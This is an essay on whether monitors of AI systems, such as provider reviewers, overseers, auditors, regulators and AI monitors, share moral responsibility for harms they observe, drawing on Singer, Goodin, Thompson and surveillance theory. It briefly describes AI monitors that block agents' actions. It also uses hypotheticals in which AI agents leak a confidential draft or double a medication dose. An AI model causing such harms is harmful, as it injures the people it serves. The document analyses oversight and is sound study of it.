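# Whether those who monitor AI systems should share responsibility for what they observe

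## Who monitors AI systems and what it means to answer for it

Monitoring artificial intelligence (AI) means observing AI systems, or the people who use them, to detect harm or rule-breaking. Companies that run chatbots scan conversations for threats of violence. Hospitals have doctors check the output of diagnostic software, governments examine developers' paperwork, and some AI systems check others. Whoever or whatever observes is the monitor, and the system, user or company being observed is the monitored party. A provider is a company that develops an AI system or offers it to the public.

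A monitor's knowledge raises two conflicting concerns. The first is that a monitor may foresee a harm, or miss it by not looking, and do nothing. People then ask whether it shares responsibility for the result. The second is that a monitor gains power over those it watches and may not be accountable to anyone for how it uses that power. Both concerns depend on the monitor, because monitors differ widely in what they see, what they can stop and whom they report to.

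### Five kinds of monitor

The monitors closest to ordinary users are a provider's own staff. At OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, automated tools select most of what these staff read. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how tools including classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and reasoning models flag accounts and conversations, which trained reviewers then assess. Other cases come from reports by users and outsiders, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*. Reviewers see the exchange itself, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time, but nothing of the user's life offline.

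These staff can cut off a user's access by disabling the account, banning the user's other accounts and trying to stop new ones. That does little to stop a person who already has a plan and a weapon. In such cases the provider can make a referral, which means telling the police or another authority about a user's conversation without being asked. OpenAI does this when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user has not spelled out a target, means and timing. Reviewers pass difficult cases to more senior staff within the company. Banned users can appeal, but only to OpenAI itself.

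Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, divide the route from a user's conversation to the state into five stages and track what changes at each: conversation, detection, review, referral and subsequent use. At detection, the purpose shifts from producing a reply to spotting a risk. At review, a person reads what the user wrote to a machine. Referral gives the text to the police, possibly with account details. Prosecutors may then use it to punish, although the company passed it on to prevent harm. A warrant requires suspicion before the search, whereas in a referral the provider finds the conversation by its own criteria and then decides whether to report it to the state.

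The human overseer of a deployed system usually monitors the system rather than its users. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define the job as monitoring the system's operation and output, and intervening when something needs correcting. One of their examples is a tool that analyses CT scans of the head for acute bleeding and highlights suspect regions. A radiologist can immediately override the tool's report on one patient. A system designer who tracks results over many patients can retrain the tool, though too late to help those patients. A hospital compliance officer can demand retraining where regulations or contracts require it. These overseers generally report inside the organisation that built or uses the system. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. However, Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly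 designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

Outside auditors and evaluators depend on the access a company gives them to examine it or its systems, and they often see a system at only one moment. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, cites a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, that audits before deployment may not capture how a system behaves once it is in use. Auditors and evaluators report their findings to the client, a public authority or the public, depending on the terms of the work.

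Auditors often have little power to stop anything. Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration, observed in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that ombudsmen and public audit offices can expose waste and suggest improvements but usually depend on parliament to enforce them. When a product cannot be sold without an auditor's approval, the auditor becomes a gatekeeper, a third party that can prevent misconduct by withholding its approval or service. NTIA took the view that some models should be independently evaluated before deployment, and a rule requiring this would make the evaluators gatekeepers.

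Depending on the statute, a regulator can demand documents, fine a company or take a product off the market. But it sees far less of a system's daily operation than the provider does, and much of its information comes from the company. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, producers of high-risk systems must carry out conformity assessments before deployment, as Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) note in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*. The regulator has the clearest line of accountability of any monitor described here, since it answers to ministers or a parliament and courts can review its decisions.

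AI systems can also be monitors. The reasoning models that flag ChatGPT conversations monitor people, and developers can use the same technique to have one AI system check another's output or planned actions for signs of trouble. Such a monitor can review far more material than any human team. A monitor that reviews logs afterwards can only raise an alarm, but one placed between an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) and the agent's tools can block an action. Both kinds of check are in use. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a separate check before the company's always-on agents act, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* includes close monitoring of how models behave in internal use. An AI monitor informs the people who set it up only if they read its reports.

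### Principals, agents and what each of them knows

Most of these arrangements begin with delegation, in which a principal hands a task to an agent, who carries it out. ("Agent" has an older and wider meaning here than in "AI agent", though an AI agent can be an agent in this sense too.) In the usual practice, as Lechterman (2021) describes it in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, the principal delegates the task and then monitors performance, and the agent owes an account on whatever terms their relationship sets.

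Agents generally know more about their own work than their principals do. This creates a problem of information asymmetry, in which one party knows something relevant that the other does not. NTIA pointed to a large asymmetry when it wrote of the "privileged knowledge" developers have of their systems.

Principals use monitors to narrow the information gap between themselves and their agents. But a monitor is also an agent, so each new one creates another information gap. The principal cannot easily tell how hard the monitor looked or whether it reported everything it found. An auditor that spent an afternoon on a model may issue a certificate that looks similar to one from an auditor that spent a month. Economists have built formal models of how to get monitors to investigate and report truthfully.

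Bovens traces a chain of delegation from voters to their representatives, then to ministers, and then to civil servants. Representatives and ministers are both agents and principals, and each agent answers to the principal directly above. A government regulator of AI is somewhere near the bottom of this chain. A provider's reviewer is on a separate chain that leads up to the company's managers and owners, and the person whose messages the reviewer reads is not one of its principals.

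An organisation can answer fully to those who authorise it while ignoring everyone else. Lechterman cites the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, who found the World Bank highly accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. The same could be true of a monitor. A review team may satisfy its managers on every measure they set, while a wrongly banned user, or the target of a threat the team dismissed, has no standing to question it.

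### Accountability and surveillance

Answering for something requires somebody to answer to, and Bovens accordingly defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, a professional body, a superior or even a journalist. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity or a call for a minister to resign. They need not follow in every case, but they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information. Bovens acknowledges that some scholars would drop this condition and count reporting and debate as enough.

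The definition is deliberately narrow and excludes some practices that are often called accountability. Transparency alone does not qualify, because publishing information gives a forum material to examine but does not guarantee that anyone in particular will examine it. After more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI promised a public safety report every six months, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. The report could still count as accountability even though the company volunteered it, since Bovens accepts that an actor can impose the obligation on itself, but only if a forum can press the company for answers and impose consequences based on them. Control is also distinct from accountability, because an order or a financial incentive can influence what an actor does without requiring the actor to explain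 it.

Surveillance is systematic observation that gives the observer knowledge of, and influence over, the observed. The observed may have no right to question the observer, or even to learn that the observation took place. Bovens's history of the word "accountability" shows how close surveillance and accountability once were. In 1085 William I of England required property holders to render a count of what they possessed. Royal agents assessed and listed the property in the Domesday Books, and the landowners had to swear loyalty to the crown. Subjects accounted to their king, but in modern political use authorities account to citizens.

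A monitor can be the forum that judges others' explanations and, at the same time, a party that must explain itself. When a provider's staff read a user's messages and the user appeals against a ban, the user explains and the company judges, so the company is the forum. Monitoring does not by itself make the company answerable to a forum of its own. Cheon and colleagues argue that the company bears the burden of justifying a referral, because it redirects the information and knows the standards by which it detected the conversation.

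### Senses of responsibility

"Responsible" has several meanings, and arguments about monitors go wrong when people switch between them. Porter and colleagues use four senses taken from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: causal, role, legal liability and moral responsibility. Answerability should be considered separately alongside these. Suppose, for example, that the CT tool misses a bleed. The radiologist on duty, whom the hospital allows ten seconds per scan, signs the report, and the patient goes home and suffers lasting damage.

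Causal responsibility depends only on what contributed to the outcome. Porter and colleagues suggest counting something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. The tool's error and the hasty signature were together enough to send the patient home, and neither would have been enough alone, so both were causes. The hospital's timetable was also a cause.

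By "having responsibilities", people usually mean having the duties of a role, such as the radiologist's duty to check the report. Porter and colleagues add that a role can be badly assigned. Its duties should be clear, suited to the context, compatible with the person's other duties, and achievable with the support available. The radiologist's duty was not achievable in ten seconds per scan.

Blame is a moral judgement, and the person who had the duty is not necessarily the one to blame. A radiologist with no real chance of catching the error deserves little blame, while a manager who kept the timetable after complaints deserves more. The tool deserves none because, in the view of Porter and colleagues, an AI system cannot choose to act differently and so can have tasks but no moral or legal duties. If the hospital had set a second AI system to check the first, the duty to check would therefore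 still rest with people or institutions.

Answerability is the duty to explain and justify one's conduct. The radiologist owes the patient an explanation of what happened, even if the radiologist is not to blame. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can be accountable for something without being responsible for it. Lechterman describes a prominent view that nobody can, and contrasts it with Helen Nissenbaum's position that a person can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a piece of technology did. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders go further and hold that an AI system itself can be accountable, since people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. Modifying the tool might prevent the next error, but it would not give the patient an explanation. Nissenbaum's position is more useful for monitors because it lets an inquiry question everyone who was watching without first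 deciding who did wrong.

Liability is a legal obligation to pay or to accept punishment for a harm. A hospital may have to compensate a patient for the negligence of a radiologist it employs, even if its directors had never heard of the case, while the radiologist pays nothing. A person can also be plainly to blame for a harm for which the law provides no remedy.

### Why sharing does not shrink anyone's part

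In most of the senses above, holding a monitor responsible does not reduce anyone else's responsibility. An actor that meets the threshold for being a cause still meets it when others do too. If a second radiologist had also signed the report, the first would have been no more careful. Similarly, if a user attacks someone after a provider's staff have read the plan, the user is as much to blame as if nobody had read it.

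People can share responsibility unequally. Bovens notes that in the fraud at Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, it matters a great deal whether someone was the director who ordered secret accounts, the head of finance who condoned them or a statistician who merely processed data. Similarly, NTIA would have AI developers and deployers share responsibility according to their roles.

Two things do change when more people are involved in an outcome. Compensation is a sum of money, so what one defendant pays may reduce what another owes. Outsiders also struggle to find out who did what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Individuals can escape judgement as a result, but that does not show that any of them did less.

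### Three questions about monitors

Whether monitors should share responsibility is really several questions, and a monitor can do well on one and badly on another.

One question is whether monitors should be responsible for how carefully they look. A radiologist who signs reports without reading them, an auditor who skips the tests and an AI provider that never builds a detection system may all truthfully say they knew nothing. Any charge against them must therefore be based on what they should have known, which requires a standard for how much checking is enough.

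Monitors may also be held responsible for what they saw and did not act on. They cannot claim that they did not see it, so the argument is about what they understood and what they could have done. This question arose after the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, because OpenAI had suspended the killer's account months earlier without telling the police.

The remaining question is how monitors use the power they gain from what they observe. A provider may monitor carefully, act promptly and still wrong someone. Cheon and colleagues point out that a referral can expose someone to investigation for confiding dangerous thoughts to a chatbot, even if they made no preparations to act on them.

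A monitor held responsible only for what it observes has a reason to observe less. Holding it responsible for inadequate monitoring as well removes that reason, but a provider that must answer for every missed threat will want to read more conversations and call the police sooner, which increases its power over users.

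## Moral arguments about whether seeing a harm creates a duty to act

A monitor that sees a harm coming and does nothing is open to blame only if it had a duty to act. The best-known arguments for such a duty concern famine, families and the welfare state, and they need some adapting before they apply to a person who reads flagged conversations or an AI agent's logs.

### The drowning child

Peter Singer wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) while refugees from East Bengal were dying for lack of food and shelter. Applied to a monitor, his argument runs like this:

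1. Suffering and death are bad.
2. If we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything morally significant, we ought to do so.
3. A monitor that sees a grave harm coming can sometimes prevent it at little cost, perhaps by alerting someone who can help.
4. In those cases, the monitor ought to prevent it.

Singer illustrates the principle with a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are trivial compared with a death. He also defends a stronger principle, that we must keep helping until we would sacrifice something of comparable importance, but the weaker one is enough for his argument. Under either principle, the duty doesn't depend on distance or on how many other people could help, so a reviewer on another continent would have as strong a duty to help a threatened family as the neighbours do.

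Singer's principle implicitly depends on knowledge, since nobody can decide to save a child they have not noticed. He points out that the Bengal emergency had received enough publicity that neither individuals nor governments could claim they did not know about it.

People who monitor AI systems rarely face a case as clear as Singer's pond. The passer-by can see that a child is drowning, knows how to save the child and harms nobody by wading in. A reviewer sees text from a stranger who may be planning a murder or drafting a crime novel, and calling the police may seriously harm an innocent person. Singer's principle allows for this, because it requires us to prevent harm only when we can do so without causing comparable harm or doing something wrong in itself. So it does not require a provider to report every alarming sentence. The provider has to judge whether the threat is likely and grave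 enough to outweigh the risk to the user.

The argument also gives only weak support for a duty to look. Reading the logs might prevent some harm, but so might many other things anyone could do with a spare hour, and the principle gives no reason why this person should spend it on these logs.

### Depending on someone's choice

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the political philosopher Robert Goodin starts from duties that nearly everyone accepts, such as those to family, friends and clients. He argues that we have these duties because such people are especially vulnerable to our choices, rather than because we took the duties on voluntarily, as is usually thought. If he is right, strangers who depend on our choices have the same kind of claim on us, even though we never promised them anything.

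*The Vulnerability Principle*, a commentary on the book, gives the example of an airline passenger who stops breathing. The duty to try to resuscitate the passenger falls on a doctor or a trained flight attendant before it falls on a philosopher in the next seat who does not know how. The commentary quotes Goodin's view that "your special ability to help" is the crucial factor in giving you the duty.

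Monitors often have this kind of special ability. If a provider's reviewers are the only people besides the user who have read a plan to attack someone, the target depends on them without knowing it. Goodin's argument also applies to a company that chooses not to look, because the target is vulnerable to that choice too.

But the user is also vulnerable to the reviewers. Someone who confides a violent fantasy to a chatbot depends on them not to mistake it for a plan. The reviewers therefore have duties to both the user and the potential victim, whose interests conflict. The stronger duty is to whoever is more vulnerable, which is usually the person facing death, but only if the threat is real.

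Goodin used the same reasoning to defend the welfare state in *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities* (1985). The political scientist Jeffrey Obler disputed that duties to needy strangers come from the same source as duties to family, and he and Goodin argued the point directly in *Defending the Welfare State* (1986). *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism*, from the same blog as the commentary, makes a more modest objection. Goodin may be right that some special duties do not come from voluntary acts, but it does not follow that none do.

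### Taking on the job

Many monitors have agreed to watch, and some draw a salary for it. The argument from role builds on that agreement:

1. A monitor has undertaken to look for a certain kind of harm.
2. Other people rely on it, and so keep less of a lookout themselves.
3. If it then fails to look or to act, they are worse off than if it had undertaken nothing.
4. The monitor therefore owes them both looking and acting, even where a bystander would owe neither.

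In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995), Goodin argues that someone who has to see to it that a dog gets fed must make sure that some arrangement for feeding it exists, check now and then that the arrangement is working, and change it if it is not. A person who never checks has not done the job, and Goodin calls them irresponsible, even if the dog has a full stomach because it raided the neighbours' rubbish. By the same standard, a monitor that never opens its logs has failed even in a month when nothing goes wrong.

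Goodin also describes a child who dies of neglect. The mother bears most of the responsibility. The neighbours saw the neglect closely and for a long time, whereas the health visitor, an official who should have been calling on the family, failed to carry out a cursory inspection. The neighbours' failure was more likely to end in a death. Yet Goodin expects his readers to hold the health visitor more responsible, because detecting neglect was the visitor's job. If he is right, a watcher who saw more is not always more responsible than one who saw less. But his only evidence is what people are inclined to say about the case, which will not persuade anyone who finds the neighbours' silence more shocking.

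A role can make someone responsible for results as well as effort. Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, notes that parents must make sure their young children eat, not just try to feed them. Few monitors could accept that kind of responsibility, since they cannot prevent every harm they look for.

The argument from role assumes that people rely on the monitor, which may not be true in every case. OpenAI has publicly described how it detects threats and when it tells the police, which gives people some reason to rely on it. A provider that promises nothing gives people less reason to rely on it, so by the argument from role alone it would owe less. The vulnerability argument adds back some of that duty, because a victim can depend on a company that never promised anything.

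### Blame for having looked

In 2010 New York City chose at random which homeless applicants would enter its Homebase programme and tracked the rest as a control group. The programme was already helping as many people as it could. Scott Stringer, the Manhattan borough president, demanded an immediate end to the experiment and accused the city of treating vulnerable people as guinea pigs.

Jai Dhyani collected this and similar episodes in an essay, *The Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics* (2015). The title refers to the idea in quantum mechanics that observing a thing changes it. Dhyani describes and rejects a moral version, in which observing or touching a problem makes a person to blame for it, or at least for not doing more. In another example, BBH Labs paid 13 homeless volunteers $20 a day plus donations to offer wireless internet at a festival in Austin, Texas. Commentators condemned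 the company, though almost nobody else was doing anything for the city's homeless people that day.

Dhyani argues, roughly, that noticing a problem does not make it worse, that people who ignore the problem are not blamed, and that it is unfair to blame someone who did no worse than those who ignored it. On this reasoning, nobody deserves blame merely for noticing a problem or for helping only a little.

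Blaming more people could also remove the unfairness. Singer agrees that noticing a problem has no special moral weight, but he would also condemn those who ignored it. Dhyani also discusses Singer's example of a child drowning in a pond, and suggests that it moves us because we have noticed that child but not the children dying far away.

Dhyani's argument goes wrong when applied to monitors because it assumes that noticing a harm changes nothing. Tracking the Homebase applicants gave New York no new way to house them, but a reviewer who reads a plan to attack a named person can now warn somebody. The reviewer's duty comes from this new ability to help. Dhyani also defends only people who did not make the problem worse, and a provider may have made it worse if its chatbot helped the user plan the attack.

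One reader of the essay objected that firms that profit from a problem may gain a reason to let it continue. That could apply to a provider that earns money from the time distressed users spend with its chatbot, although another reader pointed out that doctors profit from illness. Even so, blaming monitors for whatever they see encourages them not to look.

### Limits on what monitors owe

Singer's principle seems to require people in rich countries to work full time to relieve suffering, slowing down only when exhaustion would make them less useful. Critics object that no acceptable morality could require so much. Singer accepts that his principle is this demanding but denies that this counts against it. He writes that few people will do everything they ought to do, but that this is no evidence that they need not do it.

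Singer also answers an argument he attributes to Henry Sidgwick and J. O. Urmson, that if a moral code is far too demanding for ordinary people, they may stop obeying even its basic rules, such as the ban on murder. He thinks this is unlikely, and notes that what people will do depends heavily on what those around them do and expect. He adds that the argument applies only to what we should require of others, not to what we ourselves ought to do.

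That last reply is less useful here, because holding a monitor responsible means requiring something of it. A reviewer may think she ought to read one more conversation before going home, but her employer, or a court, has to set a standard that reviewers can meet every day, even though the queue never empties. Goodin distinguishes fixed targets, which people can hit, from receding targets, which they can only approach. Feeding a dog is a fixed target, while ensuring that nobody ever uses a chatbot to plan a crime is a receding one. It therefore makes more sense to ask how far a monitor got with the time and tools it had than whether it succeeded.

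### Many watchers

Even if somebody had a duty to act, the problem of many hands can make it hard to say who. Each person involved can usually offer an excuse, and if all the excuses are good, nobody is responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) matched these excuses to two requirements for responsibility: the person must have helped to cause the outcome, and must have done so voluntarily.

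People who deny that they caused an outcome often say that someone else would have done the same thing. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson shows that this excuse is self-defeating, because it clears one official only if another would have been responsible, and that official could make the same excuse. He therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other sufficient action.

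Monitors who stay silent have even less of an excuse. If one warning would have been enough, any of them could have prevented the harm by speaking. Goodin imagines two lifeguards who let a weak swimmer drown when either could have rescued him, and he holds each fully to blame.

Thompson argues that ignorance excuses people only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. If an oil executive should have known that crews under pressure to finish quickly are likely to compromise safety, the executive can't use as an excuse that they didn't foresee a particular crew neglecting a particular procedure. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that all their options were bad, and Thompson replies that they are still responsible for choosing among them.

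He concedes that a disaster can be far worse than the individual faults behind it, even when an inquiry has found them all. He proposes appointing overseers in advance, with a duty to monitor how the organisation works and to make or recommend changes. If they fail, people will know whom to blame. The overseers need both independence and knowledge of the organisation, and these can conflict because inside information often comes from friends who work there.

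This remedy is harder to apply when an inquiry avoids naming individuals. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for choosing not to assign individual blame. Its report used phrases such as "information was not shared", so anyone trying to redesign the agencies could not tell who had failed to share it.

### Answering without fault

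Thompson wants to find the people who could have done better. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that someone may have to answer for a harm even if she could not have foreseen it and did nothing wrong.

In one example, the leader of a research group hands her professional correspondence to an AI agent. It deals with dozens of items an hour, so approving each one would defeat the purpose of delegating, while a periodic review of overall patterns would miss too much. She oversees it mainly by deciding beforehand what its purposes and limits are and when it must consult her. Afterwards she reads the record of what it did and revises her instructions.

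Suppose the agent exposes a confidential draft through an interaction that nothing in its record could have led her to expect. Baum and colleagues hold that she owes an explanation to the collaborator whose work it was, although she is not to blame. They call this strict moral answerability. The word "strict" comes from law, where some offences require no proof of intention, recklessness or negligence. Their argument has four steps:

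1. Her role obliges her to guard against a type of harm, such as a breach of confidence.
2. A person is answerable only if she had the ability and the opportunity to respond to the reasons against what happened.
3. Taking precautions against a type of harm is a way of responding to those reasons, and she had the opportunity to take them.
4. She is therefore answerable for a harm of that type, even one that she could not foresee.

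The philosopher David Shoemaker would say that she had no such opportunity, because the opportunity has to exist in the situation at hand. Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's reply, which separates the chance to stop this particular leak from the earlier chance to guard against leaks, which she did have.

That reply is easier to accept because it has few consequences for her. She must give an explanation, and she may defend her instructions or offer an excuse. She becomes open to blame only if she can do neither. Baum and colleagues treat compensation as a separate question. Her earlier chance to take precautions would be a poor reason to dismiss her automatically, since she took them.

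Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, treat knowledge and control as necessary for moral responsibility. In their main example, a radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant but defers to an AI system that is usually more accurate, and the patient dies. They argue that clinicians, hospitals, programmers and their companies should voluntarily take on some responsibility in such cases, even though they are not to blame. This avoids stretching the idea of an opportunity, but the patient's family would depend on somebody volunteering, whereas under strict answerability they could demand an explanation.

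One objection to strict answerability concerns moral luck, where people seem more or less responsible because of things outside their control. Two principals may write equally careful instructions, but only one of their agents may meet a case that the instructions did not cover. Baum and colleagues reply that both principals are answerable for whatever falls within their roles, however things turn out. Luck affects only whether a principal can justify what happened or must offer an excuse, and innocently failing to anticipate something is a good excuse. They add that anyone who takes on a role accepts some luck with it. This reply protects the unlucky principal from unfair blame, but people demand explanations mostly after something has gone wrong, so the lucky principal will seldom have to give one.

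The other objection is that written instructions, logs and inspection schedules can create an illusion of control, because a company could keep them all in perfect order while nobody controlled anything. Baum and colleagues answer that their framework makes this illusion easier to spot. Real instructions include reasons and are more than a checklist, real inspection follows patterns across many actions, and the principal stays answerable even if she has completed every form. They admit that none of this prevents the illusion. An outsider has to expose it, and they say that institutions must give that outsider the standing and resources to challenge the principal.

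Their account covers only cases with a single human principal, not those in which several people share oversight or the principal is an institution. Most providers, auditors and regulators therefore fall outside it. However, an AI system's provider can be answerable alongside the principal under their account, and each must then answer for the whole harm.

### Four conditions and three monitors

In these arguments, a duty to act depends on four conditions: knowledge, power to intervene, role and a tolerable burden. Knowledge includes what the monitor failed to learn through its own fault, since neither Thompson nor Lang and colleagues excuse culpable ignorance. Power includes being able to tell someone else who can act. The burden includes both what the monitor would bear and what it would impose on the people it acts against, such as a user whom the police might wrongly question.

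Someone who knows of a grave harm and can prevent it at a tolerable sacrifice has a duty to do so, as in the example of a child drowning in a pond. A monitor's role adds a duty to look for harm and requires the monitor to accept a greater sacrifice to prevent it, just as a lifeguard has to enter water that a passer-by could reasonably avoid.

Suppose a contractor grades anonymous transcripts for how polite a chatbot was. In one from the previous night, the user describes a plan to poison a relative. The contractor has no name or account number, and the grading page accepts only a politeness score. She cannot stop the poisoning herself, but she can email a supervisor who is able to trace the transcript. Because this takes five minutes, she ought to do it, even though her job concerns only politeness. If the supervisor ignores the email, the contractor has done what she could. The supervisor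 is then answerable, as are the managers who knew that graders had no way to raise an alarm and left it that way. Blaming the contractor because she saw the transcript would be the mistake that Dhyani describes, and overseers do sometimes absorb blame for systems they could not control.

Suppose a pharmacy uses an AI agent to renew prescriptions. Its safety officer is supposed to read the agent's log every Friday but skips eight weeks in a row. During that time the agent doubles the dose of a blood thinner, and a patient suffers a serious bleed. The officer truthfully says he did not know. But monitoring the agent was his job, he had the power to halt it, and reading the log would have taken him an hour a week. He did not need to foresee this particular error to be responsible, because he should have known that some dosing errors were likely. On Goodin's account, he was already irresponsible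 on the first Friday he skipped. A technician who also had access to the log but never opened it is in a different position, because checking doses was not her job and she knew of no danger.

The answer would be less clear if the unread material were patients' private conversations with a chatbot. Reading them would intrude on every patient's privacy, though the great majority were in no danger. The officer might then have a duty to read only the conversations that an automated filter had flagged.

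Finally, suppose that twelve reviewers share a queue and all open the same conversation, in which a user threatens to burn down a former employer's office. Each closes it, believing that a colleague will report it. Nobody does, and the fire kills a night guard. If one report would have brought the police in time, each reviewer's silence was necessary for the death. Like the two lifeguards, each of the twelve may be fully to blame. The total compensation owed is still limited to the loss. In Goodin's example, ten yachtsmen are each fully responsible for $100 of damage to a jetty, but its owner is owed only $100 in all.

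The reviewers' best defence is that they expected someone else to report the threat. Singer accepts that what others can be expected to give affects how much each person ought to give. He also accepts that things can turn out badly when everyone does what they reasonably believe they ought to do. The defence therefore depends on whether the reviewers' belief was reasonable. If the screen showed that nobody had reported the conversation, they could have corrected their mistake by glancing at it, so the defence fails. If the screen wrongly showed that a colleague had taken the case, the reviewers have a good excuse, and the people who designed the queue owe an explanation for the error.

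The company may also never have decided whose job it was to report. Goodin holds that people are less responsible when their tasks were unclear, so each reviewer would be less to blame and their manager more. Unclear instructions would reduce each reviewer's blame by the same amount in a team of two. To fix this, Thompson would put one named reviewer in charge of each conversation. The other eleven would still have to speak up if they saw that the named reviewer had done nothing, because they would know of the danger and could message the supervisor with almost no effort.

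## Political theories of surveillance and unaccountable power

A monitor that does its duty watches people closely and acts on what it finds, and both give it power over them. Political theorists disagree about how watching produces this power and what can limit it. Much of the argument goes back to the panopticon, a prison Jeremy Bentham designed in the eighteenth century.

### Bentham's panopticon

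In 1787 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, in *Panopticon; or the Inspection-House*, described a circular building that his brother was planning in Russia. Cells line the outer wall, each with a window at the back and an iron grating at the front, so that daylight shows everything the prisoner does. The inspector occupies a lodge in the middle, behind blinds. Partitions inside the lodge block light that would otherwise show the prisoners whether anyone was there. Bentham called this "seeing without being seen" and recommended the design for factories, hospitals and schools as well.

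Bentham thought the inspector should ideally watch every prisoner at every moment. Since that is impossible, the next best thing is for prisoners to believe that someone may be watching and to have no way of checking. But he did not think this belief would last on its own, because prisoners would try small offences and then larger ones, and so learn how strict the inspection was. He therefore wanted the inspector to look as much as possible. His design also housed the inspector's family in the lodge, because he expected them to watch the cells for entertainment, as idle people in towns look out of the window.

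Bentham also wanted others to watch the inspectors. The head keeper could see the guards as easily as the prisoners, so prisoners could appeal to him if a guard mistreated them. Magistrates would check on the head keeper, and in the panopticon they would see everything at once. In an ordinary prison with 900 cells, they had to open the doors one by one while the staff tidied the other cells and coached the inmates. Bentham also wanted the doors open to the public, whom he called "the great open committee of the tribunal of the world". Even visitors who came out of curiosity would be witnesses if the keeper abused his position.

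In a footnote, however, Bentham allows for a rail to keep the visitors away from the cells and, in some cases, a ban on all conversation with the prisoners. Under such a ban, a visitor might notice that a prisoner was thin but could not ask him what food the keeper provided.

The French philosopher Michel Foucault made the panopticon a symbol of modern power in *Discipline and Punish* (1975). He argues, in a passage quoted in *Sousveillance* (Mann, Nolan and Wellman, 2003), that the panopticon's main effect is to make inmates constantly aware that they are visible. The inmates then effectively guard themselves, so surveillance can have a permanent effect even if the inspector looks only now and then, and it does not matter who the inspector is.

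Bentham expected prisoners to test the inspector, but Foucault's account leaves little room for this, so it fits best where testing is risky. A chatbot user who fears a visit from the police is unlikely to type a threat just to find out whether anyone reads it. But people restrain themselves only if they know that someone may be watching. A user who has never heard of a provider's reviewers will not hold back, yet the reviewers can still close the account or call the police. Watching can therefore give a monitor power by changing how people behave or by giving it information to use against them, and the second kind works even on people who do not know they are being watched.

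### Power that nobody uses

A monitor may have this power and never abuse it. The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that such power can still make people unfree. On his account, one person dominates another by being able to interfere in the other's choices without having to consider the other's interests. A kind master may never interfere with his slave. But this depends on the master staying kind, so the slave has reason to flatter him and avoid annoying him. Pettit contrasts his view with the idea that freedom is simply the absence of interference, which would make this slave free.

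Pettit thinks someone can interfere without dominating. A police officer who searches a house under a warrant interferes a great deal, but a judge has to approve the search, and citizens have some control over the law the judge applies. By contrast, a provider that could read any conversation and ban any user for any reason would dominate its users even if its reviewers were scrupulous and seldom banned anyone.

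Pettit's critics Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. If the master will almost certainly never interfere, the slave seems to have lost little freedom. They add that the mere capacity to interfere is everywhere, since almost any passer-by could attack us. Pettit answers that the slave is still at the master's mercy, however unlikely interference is.

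This disagreement matters less for monitors that keep records. A company with careful reviewers may be sold, or a government may demand its files. Stored conversations can also outlast the policy under which the company collected them. Even someone who cares only about the probability of interference would have to estimate it for as long as the records exist, and the company's current goodwill is a poor guide over such a long period.

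### Letting everyone watch

One proposed remedy is to let people watch those who watch them. The science-fiction writer David Brin, in *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the first chapter of his book *The Transparent Society* (1998), imagines two cities with cameras on every lamp post. Street crime has almost vanished from both. In the first city, the cameras report only to the police, who may be looking for forbidden opinions as well as muggers. In the second, any citizen can use a wristwatch to view the picture from any camera. Some indoor places have no cameras, but police headquarters does, and citizens can check that the officers in the control room are looking only for violent crime. An officer arresting a teenage shoplifter follows the rules carefully because she knows strangers are watching.

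Brin prefers the second city and doubts there is any other choice, because cameras are becoming too small and cheap for laws to keep them out. His remedy, known as reciprocal transparency, is to let everyone watch everyone else, including the powerful. He admits that this raises difficult questions, since people could, for example, use the cameras to follow someone home or have software search every crowd for one face.

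The security expert Bruce Schneier (2008), in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, objects that letting people watch each other equally does not give them equal power to act. A police officer who sees someone's identity card can search databases, create a police record or put the person on a watch list. Someone who sees the officer's card learns little more than a name.

Schneier suggests treating a person's existing power as an exponent that determines how much new information is worth to them. If two people each learn ten units of information about the other, the information is worth 10¹, or 10, to a weaker person with an exponent of 1, and 10², or 100, to a stronger person with an exponent of 2. These numbers are only an illustration, and Schneier does not say how to measure power or information. He concludes that openness in government reduces the difference in power between officials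 and citizens, while forcing ordinary people to be open increases it.

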